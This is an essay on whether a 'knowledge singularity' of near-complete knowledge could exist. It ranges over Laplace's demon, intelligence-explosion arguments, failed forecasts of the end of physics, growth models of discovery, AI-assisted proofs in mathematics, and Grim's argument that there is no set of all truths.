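# The knowledge singularity: could a future with near-complete knowledge exist?

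## What a knowledge singularity would be

A knowledge singularity would be a moment when a civilisation, or some advanced agent, suddenly comes to know nearly everything. In the strongest simple version, physicists would have the final laws, mathematicians would have the proofs, and anyone could look up what happened in a Roman street in the year 50 or what will happen in a Brazilian street next spring.

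Few writers use the phrase "knowledge singularity", and it has no standard definition, but there are many related ideas. *Emerging Memetic Singularity in the Global Knowledge Society* (2009), an online draft by Laetus in Praesens, has headings for ten kinds of singularity, from technological to spiritual, and a list of predicted endings that includes both an "end of ignorance" and an "end of knowing". Legal scholars discuss something like a knowledge singularity confined to law. This "legal singularity" is a hypothetical point beyond which lawmakers, with help from AI, have specified the law so fully that little legal uncertainty remains.

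A knowledge singularity is the sudden arrival of near-complete knowledge. A knower has near-complete knowledge of some kind of truth when it knows almost all truths of that kind, by a stated measure. A knower is whatever holds the knowledge, whether a person, a machine, or a civilisation taken as a whole.

### Two other ideas with the same name

In mathematics, a function has a singularity where, for instance, its value grows to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to human history. His colleague Stan Ulam recalled a conversation about ever-faster technical progress approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Today the term mostly concerns machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes the hypothesis as the view that self-improving artificial agents will soon become many times more intelligent than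 ordinary humans.

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument behind that view in the 1960s. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

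Philosophers still dispute the argument. Thorstad holds that it relies on growth assumptions that lack enough support. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding doubts that machines designing machines would be very different from what came before. He cites the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which designs its chips on computers that run on its earlier chips. Despite this feedback loop, the company's growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding argues that if human engineers stopped being the bottleneck, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress instead.

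The outcome of that dispute matters less here than one might expect, because an intelligence explosion concerns ability rather than knowledge. A brilliant mind shut in a room without instruments could not work out how many boulders lie on a given moon of Jupiter, however much more intelligent it became. Greater ability would presumably speed up learning a great deal, but it would not by itself supply observations that nobody has made. It would also leave open whether learning could ever be complete.

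The other idea is a limit on prediction. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, took up Good's argument but drew a different consequence. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence by one of four routes: computers, large networks of computers and their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human mind. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now placed it in the near future.

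How unpredictable the future would be after a singularity depends largely on whether the new minds are weakly or strongly superhuman, a distinction Vinge drew. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind running faster, while a strongly superhuman one differs in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog whose mind runs extremely fast. It could live through a thousand years of dog life and perhaps never arrive at a single human insight. If the new minds are as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, people have little hope of anticipating them.

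People disagree about this too. Naam, whom Vinding quotes with approval, thinks that physics, economics and game theory would still apply to such beings, so people can already work out, for example, how much computing a machine built around an entire star could do. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* sets out a more modest version of Vinge's point, in which an observer becomes less confident about a smarter agent's exact actions but more confident about their outcome.

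Either way, Vinge's wall is about the ignorance of people who try to see past the event before it happens, which is almost the reverse of total knowledge. A knower living after the event might know nearly everything. It might also be as unsure about its next century as Vinge's novelists were about theirs.

### Laplace's demon

The classic picture of complete knowledge is much older than either idea. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything that exists, and could analyse all these data. A single formula would cover everything from the largest bodies to the lightest atom. For this intelligence, Laplace wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

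The picture depends on determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature, together with the complete state of the world at one time, fix its state at every other time. If determinism is true, the demon needs only the laws, a complete description of the world at one moment and unlimited power to calculate. From these it could work out what happened at the Battle of Waterloo and what next year's weather will be. Laplace thought that astronomy gave a feeble idea of such an intelligence, but that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

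The demon is a poor model for a future knower because it is outside the world it calculates. Its calculations use no energy and take up no space, nobody reads the results, and nothing in the world changes because of them. A future machine or civilisation would be part of the world. It would have to store its knowledge physically, and its records and actions would be among the events it was trying to know.

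The philosopher Jenann Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, calls the outside view an "imaginative fiction". Cosmologists usually adopt it, and for many purposes it does no harm, but a theory of everything that exists has to include the theorist. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) calls the demon's worldly counterpart a "natural oracle", a subsystem of the universe, human or computer, that can predict all future events from knowledge of the universe's past. The distinction between demon and oracle matters because determinism, on its face, is a claim about what determines what, and it is a further claim that some part of the world could obtain the relevant information and use it.

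### Five kinds of truth

"Nearly everything" runs together truths of very different sorts, and an argument that works for one sort may have no force against another. Five kinds are worth keeping apart:

- laws of nature, such as the rule that no signal travels faster than light
- mathematical truths, such as Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime number
- past and present facts, such as the number of trees standing in Kyoto at noon today
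- future events, such as whether it will rain in Nairobi on 1 June 2090
- facts about the knower itself, such as which of two plans it will adopt tomorrow

The kinds overlap. The knower's choice of plan tomorrow is both a future event and a fact about the knower, and it raises problems as both. The kinds also depend on one another. Laplace's demon derives future events from laws and present facts, so a knower with perfect knowledge of the laws but a patchy record of the present would still forecast badly.

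A final theory of physics, which physicists sometimes speak of as the end of inquiry, would complete the laws of nature but leave particular facts unknown, such as the number of trees in Kyoto. Vinding makes a similar point in *What Might We Infer About Optimized Futures?* about civilisations at technological maturity, the state in which nearly every physically possible technology has been developed. Even if such a civilisation had solved fundamental physics early on, it could still have things to learn, such as how other civilisations tend to develop.

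### Who knows, how much, and how fast

Someone who asserts that a knowledge singularity will happen has still left three things unsaid.

What near-complete knowledge means depends partly on who does the knowing. Naam counts groups of people, working together with software and vast online stores of knowledge, as superhuman intelligences that already exist. On that reading, a civilisation knows everything in its libraries, including pairs of facts that no one has ever considered together. Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, counts an item as knowledge only after a civilisation has verified it and connected it to the rest of its picture of the world, and treats unused material in archives as passive.

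Which kind a fact belongs to also depends on the knower. Ismael imagines a database that holds all of science, and a user who asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". The database cannot answer truthfully. Any other computer could, because it would be answering an ordinary question about another machine's screen.

Judging whether we know "almost all" there is to know requires a total to measure against and a rule for weighing one truth against another. The choice of rule can completely change the answer. Dolgonosov measures knowledge by the memory space its items occupy, which is a sensible way to track growth but doesn't show how much is missing.

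In an essay on chimps and humans, Vinding argues that the step from having no conceptual models of the world to having the present collection can happen only once, and that biologists have already mapped the basics of their subject. Humanity today may therefore be a good part of the way to complete knowledge if broad explanations count most, but it has hardly started if every fact counts equally, including the position of each grain of sand. A claim of near-complete knowledge with no stated measure is thus too vague to be true or false. For mathematics, it also isn't obvious that there is a total against which to measure progress.

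The last gap is how sudden "sudden" is. Dolgonosov's model is useful here because it contains a singularity of a kind. Let *v* be the rate at which a civilisation produces knowledge. If existing knowledge helps to create new knowledge, Dolgonosov proposes, the rate accelerates in proportion to its own square:

dv/dt = av²

where *a* is the strength of the feedback. Starting from a rate v₀, the solution is v = v₀ / (1 − t/T), with T = 1/(av₀). For a long time little seems to happen. Then, as the date T approaches, the rate of discovery heads for infinity.

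This is runaway growth rather than completion. The volume of knowledge in the equation also rises without limit as T approaches, so the civilisation never runs out of things to learn. Dolgonosov does not think the singularity would occur, because limits on energy, other resources and the planet's capacity to shed heat hold production back. When the equation includes a term for those limits, the rate levels off at a constant value, and knowledge keeps accumulating at a steady pace without ever being complete.

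When Dolgonosov adds a term for lost and obsolete knowledge, a third outcome appears. If losses and shortages are large enough relative to the feedback, discovery slows to a stop and the system collapses. A civilisation that had learned everything would also make no discoveries, so a lack of new findings alone can't show whether a civilisation has collapsed or learned everything.

The literature also contains the opposite case, completion without suddenness. *Research on Artificial Intelligence Ethics Based on the Evolution of Population Knowledge Base* (2018) treats a population's knowledge as the sum of what its genes, science and technology contain. That sum tends towards omniscience at an "Omega point", a term from the French thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, which the population reaches only as time approaches infinity. A knowledge singularity requires both a ceiling on knowledge and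 a fast final climb towards it, but the literature on accelerating technology mostly passes over this combination. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), for example, treats endless acceleration as an idealisation and restricts itself to the period before any saturation point.

How fast knowledge climbs also depends on whose time is measured. Vinge considers a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, so that one week for them would be about 19,000 years of thought for the mind. Partly for this sort of reason, Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and compares what superintelligent participants and ordinary human observers might experience. Observers might see mathematics completed overnight, while those doing the work could experience a research programme longer than recorded history.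 Calendar time seems the better standard for a claim about a civilisation's future, but it makes it much easier for a climb to count as sudden.

### Three tests

Even after someone specifies the knower, the measure and the timescale, asking whether such a state could exist involves three questions, and people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

The weakest requirement is that the state be coherent, meaning free of contradiction. A knower that knows every truth and also knows that there is a truth it doesn't know fails this requirement, so no technology could produce one.

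A coherent state may still be physically impossible. The idea of an observer with a perfect record of every atom is not obviously contradictory. But whether anything made of atoms could hold such a record is a question about storage, energy and the speed of light, so the answer depends on the laws of nature.

Finally, even if near-complete knowledge is physically possible, it may not last. A knower that had every past and present fact at the end of Monday would need to add all of Tuesday's by the end of Tuesday while keeping the old ones. Dolgonosov notes that knowledge that falls out of use takes money and time to revive. Vinding points out that even a probe with the best possible technology would have limited memory and would need to fill it selectively. Knowledge of the laws of nature looks much easier to maintain than knowledge of the facts because, as far as anyone can tell, no new laws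 appear over time.

The tests get harder in that order. A contradiction rules out a state under any physics, so the logical objections to complete knowledge are the strongest where they succeed. Objections based on limited resources apply only in a universe like this one. The tests apply separately to each kind of truth, so a knower could in principle know all truths of one kind permanently, know all truths of another only briefly, and never come close to knowing all of a third.

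The central objection to a knowledge singularity is that an advanced knower, however much it had learned, would remain ignorant of much of the future, especially whatever depended on its own later discoveries and choices. For example, it might have a complete theory of physics but still not know what it would think a year later.

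## How knowledge might be nearly completed, and how fast

Some kinds of knowledge are already close to complete. Nobody expects explorers to find another continent on Earth. Chemists have filled every place in the periodic table from element 1 to 118. They may one day make heavier elements, but there is no room for a new one between carbon and nitrogen. People who think science could end usually suppose that the laws of nature also form a fairly short list, in which each item can be discovered only once.

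### Laws that researchers find only once

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued along these lines in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). He had worked in molecular genetics since its early days, when physicists wondered whether the known laws of physics could explain genes, and he thought the field had since become respectable and dull.

Dickerson and Delbruck, two Caltech professors who each reviewed the book in 1970, describe Stent's forecast. Stent thought that chemistry and biology had run out of deep problems or soon would. He granted that physics and mathematics were open-ended. But he thought physics was becoming too expensive, and it was less and less clear what physicists were ultimately trying to find out. Mathematics might become too hard for the human brain, which did not evolve to do it. He also expected people to lose interest, because the security that progress brings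 would weaken the ambition that drives it. The hippies outside his laboratory in Berkeley looked to him like an early sign of this.

Dickerson complained that Stent gave opposite reasons for saying that sciences were at a dead end: chemistry and biology because their subject matter was finite, and physics because its subject matter was infinite. The two claims are compatible, but they describe different ways for research to end. It can stop because there is nothing left to find, or because people can't afford to go on, aren't clever enough, or no longer care. In the last three cases, their knowledge may be nowhere near complete.

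The science journalist John Horgan made a similar case in *The End of Science* (1996), and *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science* (Horgan, 2026) restates it. He argues that science has already succeeded so well that no future discovery will match relativity, quantum theory, evolution or the genetics of DNA. But he also thinks that scientists will never explain how the universe began, how life began or how matter produces a conscious mind. Instead, they will turn to speculation that nobody can confirm, which he calls "ironic science". If he is right, there will be no knowledge singularity, even for the laws of nature, because the largest questions will stay open.

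Molecular biology became interesting again after Stent wrote, when biologists sequenced the first genomes and discovered that cells cut and splice their RNA. A biologist interviewed by Web of Stories recalls the belief in the 1960s that the field had solved its problems in outline and that only routine work remained. That routine work then led to important problems that nobody could have foreseen. Stent might answer that these discoveries filled in the outline without changing it. Whether he was wrong depends on how much the outline matters compared with the details.

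Physicists have made the same sort of forecast, and the best-known failure is from 1894. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, an address at the University of Chicago, the American physicist Albert Michelson said it seemed probable that most of the grand underlying principles of physics were firmly established. He warned that it is never safe to say physics has no more marvels in store, but added, quoting an eminent colleague, that future truths would be found in the sixth place of decimals. In 1903 he went further, writing that physicists had discovered all the more important fundamental laws and that the chance of new findings ever replacing them was "exceedingly remote". Two years later Einstein published special relativity, and by the end of the 1920s quantum mechanics had replaced the older account of matter.

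Michelson was right, though, to advise looking for discoveries in small discrepancies. One of his examples was the planet Neptune, which astronomers found by following up small irregularities in the motion of Uranus. A similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, of 43 arcseconds per century, turned out to be evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity. Michelson expected such discrepancies to add to the established laws, but some of them overthrew those laws.

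A record like this should count little against the next forecast, because we should expect a run of failures whether or not the list of laws is finite. Even if it is finite, every forecast of its completion will fail except the last. The record does show that a leading scientist's feeling of being nearly finished is poor evidence that the list is nearly complete. In 1894 nobody could have listed the force that holds atomic nuclei together among the unsolved problems, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. It is also unclear whether a civilisation could ever recognise that its list was complete.

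Physicists today know of some specific gaps in their knowledge, and the cosmologist Stephen Hawking once thought they might close them quickly. His April 1980 lecture, "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?", considered the chances of finding a complete unified theory by the end of the century. With the century almost over, he conceded in *The Theory of Everything* that physicists seemed unlikely to find one in time.

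By the time he wrote *Godel and the End of Physics* (2002), Hawking had stopped expecting a complete theory of physics. He used Laplace's standard for completeness, under which the laws would allow prediction to any accuracy, at least in principle. The Standard Model, the best theory of particles, leaves out gravity and depends on 24 numbers that physicists have to measure because they can't derive them. M-theory, the leading candidate to replace it, is a collection of theories that each work in a certain range of conditions, and no single formulation covers every case.

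Hawking came to suspect that no finite set of statements could give a complete theory of the universe. He compared the situation with Gödel's theorem, by which no finite system of axioms can prove every mathematical result. He also pointed out that physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe, that storing a model takes energy, and that too much information in one place would collapse into a black hole. He said he was now glad that the search for understanding would never end.

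Hawking's argument is an analogy backed by some disappointing experience, and he did not present it as a proof. Gödel's theorem concerns what follows from a set of rules, and even a short, complete list of rules can leave questions about its consequences open. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, yet astronomers using it can't say for certain whether Mercury will collide with Venus in the next few billion years. So Hawking's reversal is a good reason to doubt that a final theory would let anyone predict everything, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the list of laws is finite.

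His last view, developed with the cosmologist Thomas Hertog, raises a different difficulty. According to IAI's *Stephen Hawking's radical final theory*, the two argued that the laws of physics themselves evolved. If so, a civilisation seeking complete knowledge would also have to recover the earlier laws from whatever traces survive.

### Technological maturity

Technology might also run out of room to improve, even if nobody announces a final theory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this state, technological maturity, as economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels. Vinding calls such futures "optimized", referring to practical limits in areas such as computing, data storage, travel, materials and precise manufacturing.

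Vinding puts the probability of futures with near-complete knowledge at perhaps more than 10%. Agents with goals usually want better tools, and the history of technology suggests that they can get them without a common plan, just by pursuing aims such as cheaper energy and faster computers. One objection is that physics may allow far more than anyone now imagines. Vinding replies that people would presumably discover those further possibilities and exhaust them too, only later. He estimates that information processing could reach its limits within about 250 years if present growth continued. But he also gives reasons to expect growth to slow, including the end of Moore's law (the doubling of chip capacity about every two years), so the estimate is rough.

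A mature civilisation would have built nearly the best instruments that physics allows, and would presumably have used them. Any law it had still missed would be one that no practical instrument could reveal, or that made no difference to any machine it could build. This seems to be the best argument that knowledge of the laws of physics could become nearly complete. It assumes only that technology has limits and that somebody eventually reaches them, so it doesn't require confidence about what form the final theory will take.

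The argument does much less for other kinds of truth. Vinding lists four things that could still change over time, or differ between civilisations, once hardware had stopped improving:

- how far a civilisation expands into space
- what information it has
- which algorithms it uses to organise and process that information
- its goals and values

Two civilisations might both have the most advanced computers possible and run entirely different software on them. Vinding speculates that the most valuable thing for either to learn would be what the other is like. Each could guess the other's hardware from its own, because their technologies would be much the same, but it could not guess the other's institutions, values and ways of making decisions that way. Aggressive expansion could conflict with this learning, because it might destroy the younger societies that a civilisation could have learned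 most from.

Technological maturity would probably slow learning as well. Once instruments and computers stop improving, more research needs more material and energy. If a civilisation spreads outwards at a fixed speed, its territory grows with the cube of time, which is slower in the long run than growth at any constant percentage rate.

### How sudden the last stretch could be

The most striking recent evidence about speed comes from mathematics. After OpenAI announced in September an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026) asked whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out (Williams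 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It also settled hundreds of results that mathematicians had proved on the assumption that the hypothesis was true (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). But it left a new question, because, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard put it, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Chess has a fixed number of positions, but Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, says that the space of mathematical problems is infinite, with no upper limit on difficulty, and that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation.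 The proofs of 2026 are good evidence that a question can stay open for over a century and then be solved quickly, but they are not evidence that we are running out of questions.

Simple growth equations help to show what a sudden completion would require. Let K be the amount of knowledge, by whatever measure, and K₀ the amount today. Suppose that

dK/dt = aK^(1+e)

where *a* sets the overall speed and *e* sets how strongly knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. If *e* is zero, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year and is finite at every date. If *e* is positive, the percentage itself keeps rising. Integrating from today gives

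1/K₀^e − 1/K^e = e·a·t

Knowledge becomes infinite when the term 1/K^e falls to zero, which happens at the time

T = 1/(e·a·K₀^e)

If *e* = 1, knowledge follows the same curve as the rate of discovery in Dolgonosov's model. If aK₀ is also 0.02 a year, knowledge initially grows at 2% a year, and T is 1/0.02, or 50 years. Knowledge doubles by year 25 and reaches ten times its starting level by year 45. It reaches 100 times that level six months before T, and 1,000 times that level 18 days before T.

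The date is very sensitive to *e*. With the same starting growth rate of 2% but *e* = 0.1, the blow-up takes 500 years, and if *e* is zero or negative it never happens. Curves of this kind also have a poor record of prediction. Thorstad describes a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if growth of this kind continued. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and the projections Thorstad cites show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

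Let M be the finite total of knowledge that a knowledge singularity requires, if such a total exists. K can't exceed M, so it can't become infinite, and the equation above must fail before T. If M were a thousand times what is known today, the equation would fail at least 18 days before T. A knowledge singularity therefore can't be a singularity in the mathematical sense, and is at most a very steep rise that levels off.

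The standard curve that levels off is the logistic:

dK/dt = rK(1 − K/M)

In this model, the ratio of the known to the unknown, K/(M − K), grows at a constant rate, r. The ratio is 9 when a civilisation knows 90% of the total and 99 when it knows 99%. Growing by that factor of 11 takes ln(11)/r, or about 2.4/r, which is 120 years at 2% a year. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 220 years at the same rate, so the next 9 percentage points take more than half as long as the previous 80.

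Another possibility is that researchers discover a fixed share of whatever is left each year:

dK/dt = r(M − K)

Discovery is then fastest at the start and slows from there, with no sudden jump. The unknown remainder shrinks by a factor of ten every ln(10)/r years, which is 115 years at r = 2% a year, so getting from 90% to 99% takes as long as getting from 99% to 99.9%.

Someone who believes in a knowledge singularity can do better by combining the feedback of the first equation with the ceiling of the second:

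dK/dt = aK²(1 − K/M)

Suppose the civilisation starts with a thousandth of the total knowledge and an annual growth rate of about 2%. It needs nearly 50 years to reach 10%, then takes eight months to go from 10% to 90% and another six and a half weeks to reach 99%. That is sudden by any reasonable standard, so a finite total rules out a true blow-up but not a knowledge singularity. However, at the halfway mark the civilisation would have to be learning about 125,000 times as fast as it was at the start, and the feedback would have to stay strong throughout.

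### What slows research down

The historical evidence mostly suggests that the feedback weakens. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest live deeper and are harder to fool. His main figure comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, halving roughly every ten years. Moore's law held over that period only because the industry kept adding people and money.

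Other fields show the same pattern. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

These figures bear on the exponent *e*. Suppose that research effort grows as K^b and each unit of effort yields discoveries in proportion to K^(1−d), where *b* measures how much new knowledge increases research effort and *d* measures how much it makes further discoveries harder. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to the product, K^(1+b−d), so *e* is *b* − *d*. Knowledge explodes only if *b* is greater than *d*, meaning that new knowledge increases effort more than it makes discoveries harder.

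With human researchers, *b* is modest, because a discovery in physics does not produce more physicists very quickly. Machines are the best reason to think that this could change, since a civilisation can run as many copies of a capable program as its computers allow. Research productivity falls partly because bodies of knowledge grow very large, and Thorstad accepts that machines would cope with this better than people. But he argues that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problems, whoever is doing the research. That seems right, though it doesn't settle whether *b* or *d* is larger.

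Falling productivity is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a field is nearly finished or that its remaining discoveries have become very hard to make. If most of a field's big discoveries have already been made, productivity should fall in roughly the way the fixed-share equation describes. The figures for drugs and chips fit both explanations.

In mathematics, some discoveries have recently become cheaper. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Experts refereed answers from four systems, which used models available to the public in late May 2026. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. According to a report summarised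 in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Horgan wrote in February that he doubted AI would lead to genuine breakthroughs. That doubt looks mistaken for mathematics, although his examples were cures for cancer and schizophrenia and answers to the cosmic mysteries.

AI may raise new questions faster even as it answers existing ones faster. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports a prediction by Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, that AI will soon be superhuman at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proving things.

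Proofs are also arriving faster than people can absorb them. Tao traces the stages a result goes through after it is proved: checking, clear exposition, acceptance by other mathematicians, and finally a place in the textbooks. He expects AI-generated proofs to pile up before each stage, and considers the last one both the slowest and the most valuable. Torres notes that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. At a hundred pages a day, a mathematician would need almost seven years to read them. This delay may not matter if the knower is a machine, but if the knower is human civilisation, and an item counts only once people have connected it to the rest of what they know, knowledge can grow only as fast as people come to understand it.

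Mathematics is a special case because, as Tao points out, a proof needs no real-world data and no experiment to confirm it. This is part of the reason AI companies concentrated on mathematics. Most other research has steps that depend on the world outside the computer. Thorstad uses an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues to show how such steps limit the overall speed. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. For example, a ten-year project that includes one year of waiting for cells to grow will always take at least a year.

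In one of the best-known forecasts, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. If a tenth of the work can't be hurried, the other nine-tenths would have to become almost instantaneous to reach that speed. At a logistic growth rate of 2% a year, going from 90% to 99% of complete knowledge takes 120 years, so it would still take 12 if biology sped up tenfold. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, goes further and predicts "the discovery of all of physics". MIT FutureTech describes its own position as cautiously ambivalent.

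Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2008 blog post that greater intelligence alone would not make research fast. He was criticizing "thinkism", the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve problems just by thinking about them. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply on another blog, quotes the post at length. Kelly held that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing literature and contemplating it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He allowed that simulations can run fast, but said researchers have to test them against real cells, which takes time.

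The first part of the reply in *Think Twice* is that people often overlook what they could already work out. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but no one saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. A better thinker might find a great deal in data people have already collected.

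Experiments can also go faster. Researchers could run each one more quickly, waste less, run many in parallel, and choose the most informative ones first. A higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. During the Second World War, six years of well-funded effort brought radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, which suggests that the usual pace of research is well below the maximum.

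Kelly's strongest claim, that thinking alone yields almost nothing, is wrong for the reasons given in the first part of this reply. For example, people could have invented the balloon centuries earlier without learning any new fact about nature, although somebody still had to build one and see it fly. Kelly's claim about time is more convincing. Researchers can wait for fewer experiments by choosing them well and running them in parallel, but neither shortens the longest experiment.

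Together, the two sides suggest that a much more intelligent knower would learn in two phases. It would first learn quickly, perhaps very quickly, by working out whatever the existing data implied. After that, much of its progress would depend on how quickly it could build instruments and how long the processes it studied took. Finding out whether a drug taken at forty prevents dementia at seventy, for example, takes thirty years, however many scientists run the trial. A superhuman researcher might shorten that by finding a reliable early sign of the disease in existing hospital records, but it would have to wait if the records contained no such sign.

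## Whether there is a total of truths to approach

Each of the curves that level off includes a number M, the total amount there is to know. For the chemical elements from 1 to 118, M is 118. It isn't clear that truths in general have such a total, and if they don't, knowing "nearly everything" can't mean knowing an amount close to M.

### Grim's argument

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with God. They usually define omniscience as knowledge of every true proposition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*. A proposition is roughly what a sentence states. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988), Patrick Grim argued that nothing could be omniscient because there is no set of all truths.

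His argument uses Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three truths, for example, has eight subsets, counting the empty one and the whole set. For an infinite set, "more" means that any attempt to pair each subset with its own member will leave some subset without a partner. For any such pairing, there is a subset D containing every member that doesn't belong to the subset it is paired with. If D had a partner, that partner would belong to D exactly if it didn't belong to D. This is impossible, so D has no partner. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case differing from every entry on a supposedly complete list.

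Grim applies the theorem to truths:

1. Suppose there is a set T that contains every truth.
2. Pick one truth, such as that snow is white. For each subset of T, this truth either belongs to the subset or doesn't, and either way there is a truth about the matter. Different subsets give different truths.
3. There are therefore at least as many truths as subsets of T.
4. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
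5. There are therefore more truths than T contains, which contradicts the first step.

Any set of truths therefore leaves some truth out. Grim suggests, but does not claim to prove, that knowledge has no maximum, just as there is no largest number. He says omniscience is impossible "within any logic we have". Bertrand Russell described a related paradox about propositions in 1903, as *Predicativity, the Russell-Myhill Paradox, and Church's Intensional Logic* (2015) recounts.

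The argument also rules out some smaller totals. It works for any kind of truth where a statement about which truths belong to a set is itself a truth of that kind. Mathematical truths probably qualify, since set membership is a mathematical matter. Laws of nature don't, because it isn't a law of nature that a certain set of laws includes the law of gravity. *Truth without truths* (Catterson, 2023) gives a version for contingent truths, those that could have been false. For each set of them there is a contingent truth that everything in the set is true, and again there are too many sets for a total to exist.

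The truths that Grim's argument adds are not very interesting. They concern which truths belong to which collections, and a knower that missed only these could still cure every disease and predict every eclipse. The argument matters here mainly because it casts doubt on whether there is a total of truths, and a phrase like "99% of truths" makes sense only if there is one.

### Speaking of all truths without a set

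The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in letters published in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993). Plantinga was inclined to agree that there is no set of all truths, but he didn't see why omniscience needs one. People can say that every proposition is either true or not true without gathering the propositions into a set. In the same way, a being could know every truth even though no set contains them all.

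Grim answered that logicians explain the word "every" by specifying a set of things for it to cover. He also restated his argument without sets. Suppose some property applies to all and only the truths. By Cantor's reasoning, there are more properties that apply to one or more of these truths than there are truths, and there is a distinct truth about each such property.

The restated argument needs a diagonal property, one that applies to a truth exactly when the property paired with that truth doesn't. Plantinga then denied that this property exists, because he thought its existence was less obvious than the principle that every proposition is either true or not true. Grim replied that the problem would come back, because even if the diagonal isn't a property, it is at least a specification, and there is a distinct truth about each specification too. He added that mathematicians who rejected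 diagonals in general would lose much of the theory of infinite sets and Gödel's theorem.

Plantinga also argued that Grim's position defeats itself. If there are no propositions about all propositions, then that claim, which is about all propositions, doesn't exist either. Grim admitted the difficulty. He preferred to assert no general conclusion and instead to show what was missing from any particular totality someone proposed. Plantinga responded that even these case-by-case arguments have premises about all propositions. The exchange ended without agreement, though Lembke (2012) judges that Plantinga won decisively.

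The logician George Boolos had helped explain how people can talk about many things without treating them as a set. Nobody can translate the sentence "some critics admire only one another" into the usual logic of single objects without bringing in something like a set of critics (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Plural Quantification*). Boolos thought we should read the plural as being about the critics themselves, not a set of them. On this reading, we can talk about all the sets that don't contain themselves, although Russell's paradox shows that they can't form a set. Salvatore Florio and Øystein Linnebo disagree. They hold that specifying some objects may be enough to determine a set of them, and they avoid the paradox by restricting which pluralities there are.

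Others reply to Grim by questioning how he counts truths. In *A neglected response to the Grim result*, Beall (2000) considers the view that a proposition is a function that assigns true or false to each possible world. On that view there is only one necessary truth, because only one function assigns "true" to every world. Grim's extra truths about set membership are all necessary, so he has counted the same truth many times. This blocks his argument, but it would be a poor way to measure knowledge. Every theorem of mathematics would be the same truth as 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone who knew that 1 + 1 = 2 would know all of mathematics.

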